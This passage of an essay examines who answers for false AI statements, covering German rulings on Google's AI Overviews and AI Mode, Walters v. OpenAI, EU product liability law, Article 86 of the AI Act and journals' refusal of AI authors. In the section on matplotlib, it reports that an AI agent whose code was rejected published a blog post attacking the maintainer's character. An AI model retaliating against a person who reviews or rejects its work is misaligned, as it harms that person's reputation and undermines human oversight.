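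The judgment is dated 28 May 2026, although Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, and other reporters gave the date as 12 June. Foo (2026) reported in *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* that Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it would appeal. Google then settled, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* reports that neither side would say whether money changed hands.

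Other German courts have reached different positions:

- **Hamburg, September 2025.** An overview contained harsh customer criticism of a company, which the company said was invented. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), the court attributed the overview to Google but didn't make Google liable for every slip. Google had to react once the company showed that the claim was false, and it had ignored the company's request.
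- **Berlin, June 2026.** A perfume maker objected to overviews that named its brands beside links to cheap imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) refused its application. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* reports that the court regarded an overview as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability.
- **Aachen, September 2026.** Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in conversation, gave a doctor's name to someone else's sexual offence. The court followed Munich and acted without first hearing Google, which can still challenge the order.

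Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* points out that the summary in the Berlin case accurately repeated what other sites said, while those in the Munich and Aachen cases made connections that no source had made. A rule that Google answers for whatever the summary adds could fit all three results. But the Berlin court described an overview as a search result, while the Munich court described it as a statement. These descriptions conflict, and an appeal court will eventually have to choose between them.

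The Munich and Hamburg decisions are more alike than they appear. The Munich judges considered requiring Google to check a claim only after a complaint, and noted that the publishers had complained by email and through Google's own form. Under either approach, the procedure resembles Michael Williams's default and challenge model, in which Google may leave a claim up until someone raises a real doubt, and must then support or withdraw it. In Hamburg, Google could not produce sound sources. In Aachen, the doctor sent a detailed explanation, and Google replied weeks later that it would do nothing.

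Schneier and Sanders want the law to treat an AI system as it treats a company's human agents. If hired writers had composed Google's search summaries, they argue, Google would be liable, so it shouldn't escape liability by using software. They estimate that Google could be publishing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the real number is lower, but their main argument doesn't depend on it. One difference between employees and software is that an employee who invented an accusation would have to explain it to her employer, who could pass the explanation on. When software produces one, the company has to work out for itself what went wrong, if it can.

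### Why the claim against OpenAI failed

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, lost a case about an equally false statement. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. In ChatGPT's summary, the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money as its treasurer. Walters had never held that post, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Riehl soon found that the summary was false and never published it.

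Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia state court decided *Walters v. OpenAI* in the company's favour without a trial. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, since ChatGPT had shown him a warning that it couldn't open the link and OpenAI warned all users about errors. It also found that Walters had suffered no loss and hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault.

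To show fault in such a case, a private person has to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable one would. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the chance that it was. The court found neither. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned people about those that remained, and Walters had no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. The court refused to infer negligence merely from OpenAI's release of a product it knew could make mistakes, because that would impose liability without fault.

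The actual malice test fits language models especially badly. It depends on the publisher's state of mind about a particular statement, but nobody at OpenAI had ever thought about Walters and embezzlement. If only a human mind counts, a company whose software writes the accusations will almost never have acted with actual malice until somebody complains and its staff learn of the claim and decide what to do.

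| Ruling | What the claimant wanted | Did carelessness matter? | Did it help the company that people could check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Money | Yes, and the tribunal found it | No |
| Hamm | Mainly an order to stop | No, though the court would have found it | No |
| Munich | An order to stop | No | No |
| *Walters* | Money | Yes, and the court didn't find it | Yes, together with the warnings |

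The outcomes depend partly on what the claimant wants, so the cases don't simply show that Canada and Germany are strict and America lenient. A claimant can get a statement removed by showing who controls it, but one seeking compensation usually also has to show that somebody was at fault. The result can then depend on how closely the court examines the defendant's conduct. The Georgia court considered OpenAI's precautions, whereas the tribunal in *Moffatt* had none to consider.

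California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". As DLA Piper notes, they may still dispute causation, foreseeability and the claimant's share of the fault. The statute wouldn't have helped Walters, because OpenAI won on his failure to show that the company itself had been careless, not by blaming ChatGPT.

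### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In all these cases a company was running the software under its own name. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes a case in which no company did. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who reviews contributions to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code from "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a platform that lets people give agents a personality and goals and leave them to work online. Matplotlib had just begun requiring every contribution to have a human contact who can take responsibility for the changes, and the agent's code had none.

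The agent then published a blog post about Shambaugh, using public information it had collected to portray him as an insecure man protecting his influence. Journalists covered the story, and search engines indexed the post.

HIIG distinguishes content responsibility, where someone answers for a particular harmful statement, from system responsibility, where someone answers for creating or running a system that can produce such statements. HIIG thinks system responsibility may suit this case better, because no human decided what the agent would write.

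The distinction affects what Shambaugh could ask. He could ask whoever is responsible for the statement, "What makes you think I acted out of fear of competition?" and demand that they support the claim or take it back. He could ask whoever set up the agent, "Why could it publish attacks on named people without your approval?" Someone who had tested the agent carefully and limited what it could post might have a good answer to the second question but none to the first, because the accusation about his motives would still be baseless.

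System responsibility therefore can't fully replace content responsibility. Unless someone is responsible for the statement itself, nobody has to withdraw it, and Shambaugh mainly needs a withdrawal. The Munich court's approach would give him one by making whoever offers and controls the system remove the statement, without pretending that a human wrote the post. But while Google was easy to find, an agent's operator may be anonymous, and the people who trained the model or wrote the platform have much less control over what one agent posts.

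HIIG also suggests that the EU's AI Act already covers OpenClaw agents, through its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. That seems doubtful, because a program that lets an agent call somebody else's model isn't a model. The developer has those duties, but they concern risks across all the model's uses and give Shambaugh no way to get an answer about the post.

### Software, information and explanations in EU law

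The EU's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer has to compensate people for death, injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective product, meaning one that is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, provided that the claimant shows a defect is likely.

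This could help the patient who bled after taking the two drugs, but it wouldn't have helped the others. Moffatt lost only money, and the publishers and Shambaugh suffered damage to their reputations, neither of which the directive covers. It also exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Even the patient faces a difficulty, because the directive's preamble says that information, unlike software, isn't a product. It gives the contents of media files and e-books as examples. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old rules in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have printed minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured herself. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

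The assistant's vendor could argue that "safe together" is information, like the horseradish tip. The patient could reply that the defect lies in software that cites guidelines it hasn't opened, and that the false sentence is only a result of that defect. The patient seems to have the better argument, because the court in *Krone* treated the advice as a service unrelated to the physical newspaper, whereas the assistant's purpose is to produce answers. But a vendor whose software displayed an accurate copy of a mistaken guideline would be in a position much closer to the newspaper's, and many real errors will fall between these two cases.

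The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, comes closer to a duty to give reasons. Under Article 86, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. They can do so only if the system is used for a purpose listed as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring or welfare benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must think that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system to decide must give the explanation, not the system or its developer.

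The Act originally set this right to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the August 2026 date arguably still holds. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and it may have little practical effect until the other rules for them apply.

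Article 86 probably wouldn't help the patient in any case, because a program that checks drug combinations is more likely to count as a medical device, and medical devices are on a separate list that the article doesn't mention. The Act didn't help the Munich publishers either. LG München I noted that at most it let them complain to a market regulator, in addition to their ordinary remedies.

Where the right applies, it creates most of what Bovens means by accountability, but it doesn't settle whether the explanation has to match what happened inside the model. A bank could truthfully say it refused a loan because of a low score without knowing why the score was low.

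### Why journals refuse AI authors

Publishers had to decide who answers for AI statements before most courts did. In early 2023 a nursing journal published an article that listed ChatGPT as an author, and later issued a correction removing ChatGPT from the author list. In January that year, *Nature* announced that it wouldn't accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and software can't be. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, soon took the same position, adding that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright because it isn't a legal entity.

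The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has the most detailed rule. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to draft or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. An AI system could arguably do the first two. The committee excludes AI systems from authorship because they can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. People may use AI tools if they disclose it, and they are responsible for whatever the tools produce.

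Journals print papers by authors who died before publication and, like an AI system, can't answer questions. But a dead author could have agreed to answer while she was alive, and her co-authors can usually explain what she did. Particle physics papers with thousands of authors are a more serious problem for requiring authors to answer for their work, because no single author could defend the whole paper. The medical editors allow for this in their rule by expecting each author to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts. An AI system can't be responsible for its part, so a human author has to know that part well enough to defend it.

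These publishers' rules come closer to epistemic accountability than any of the court rulings. They apply before anything goes wrong and hold authors to standards of evidence whether or not a mistake hurts anyone. The usual consequence is a correction or retraction. Matplotlib's rule about a human contact works the same way for code. All of these rules require what Sparrow and Flenady call vouching, without settling whether a machine can believe or assert anything.

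These rules don't ensure that the person who vouches for a statement has checked it. Authors can sign papers without reading every reference, and a tired researcher may pass on an invented citation, as the pharmacist did. But an editor who finds one can at least ask the researcher whether she opened the source.
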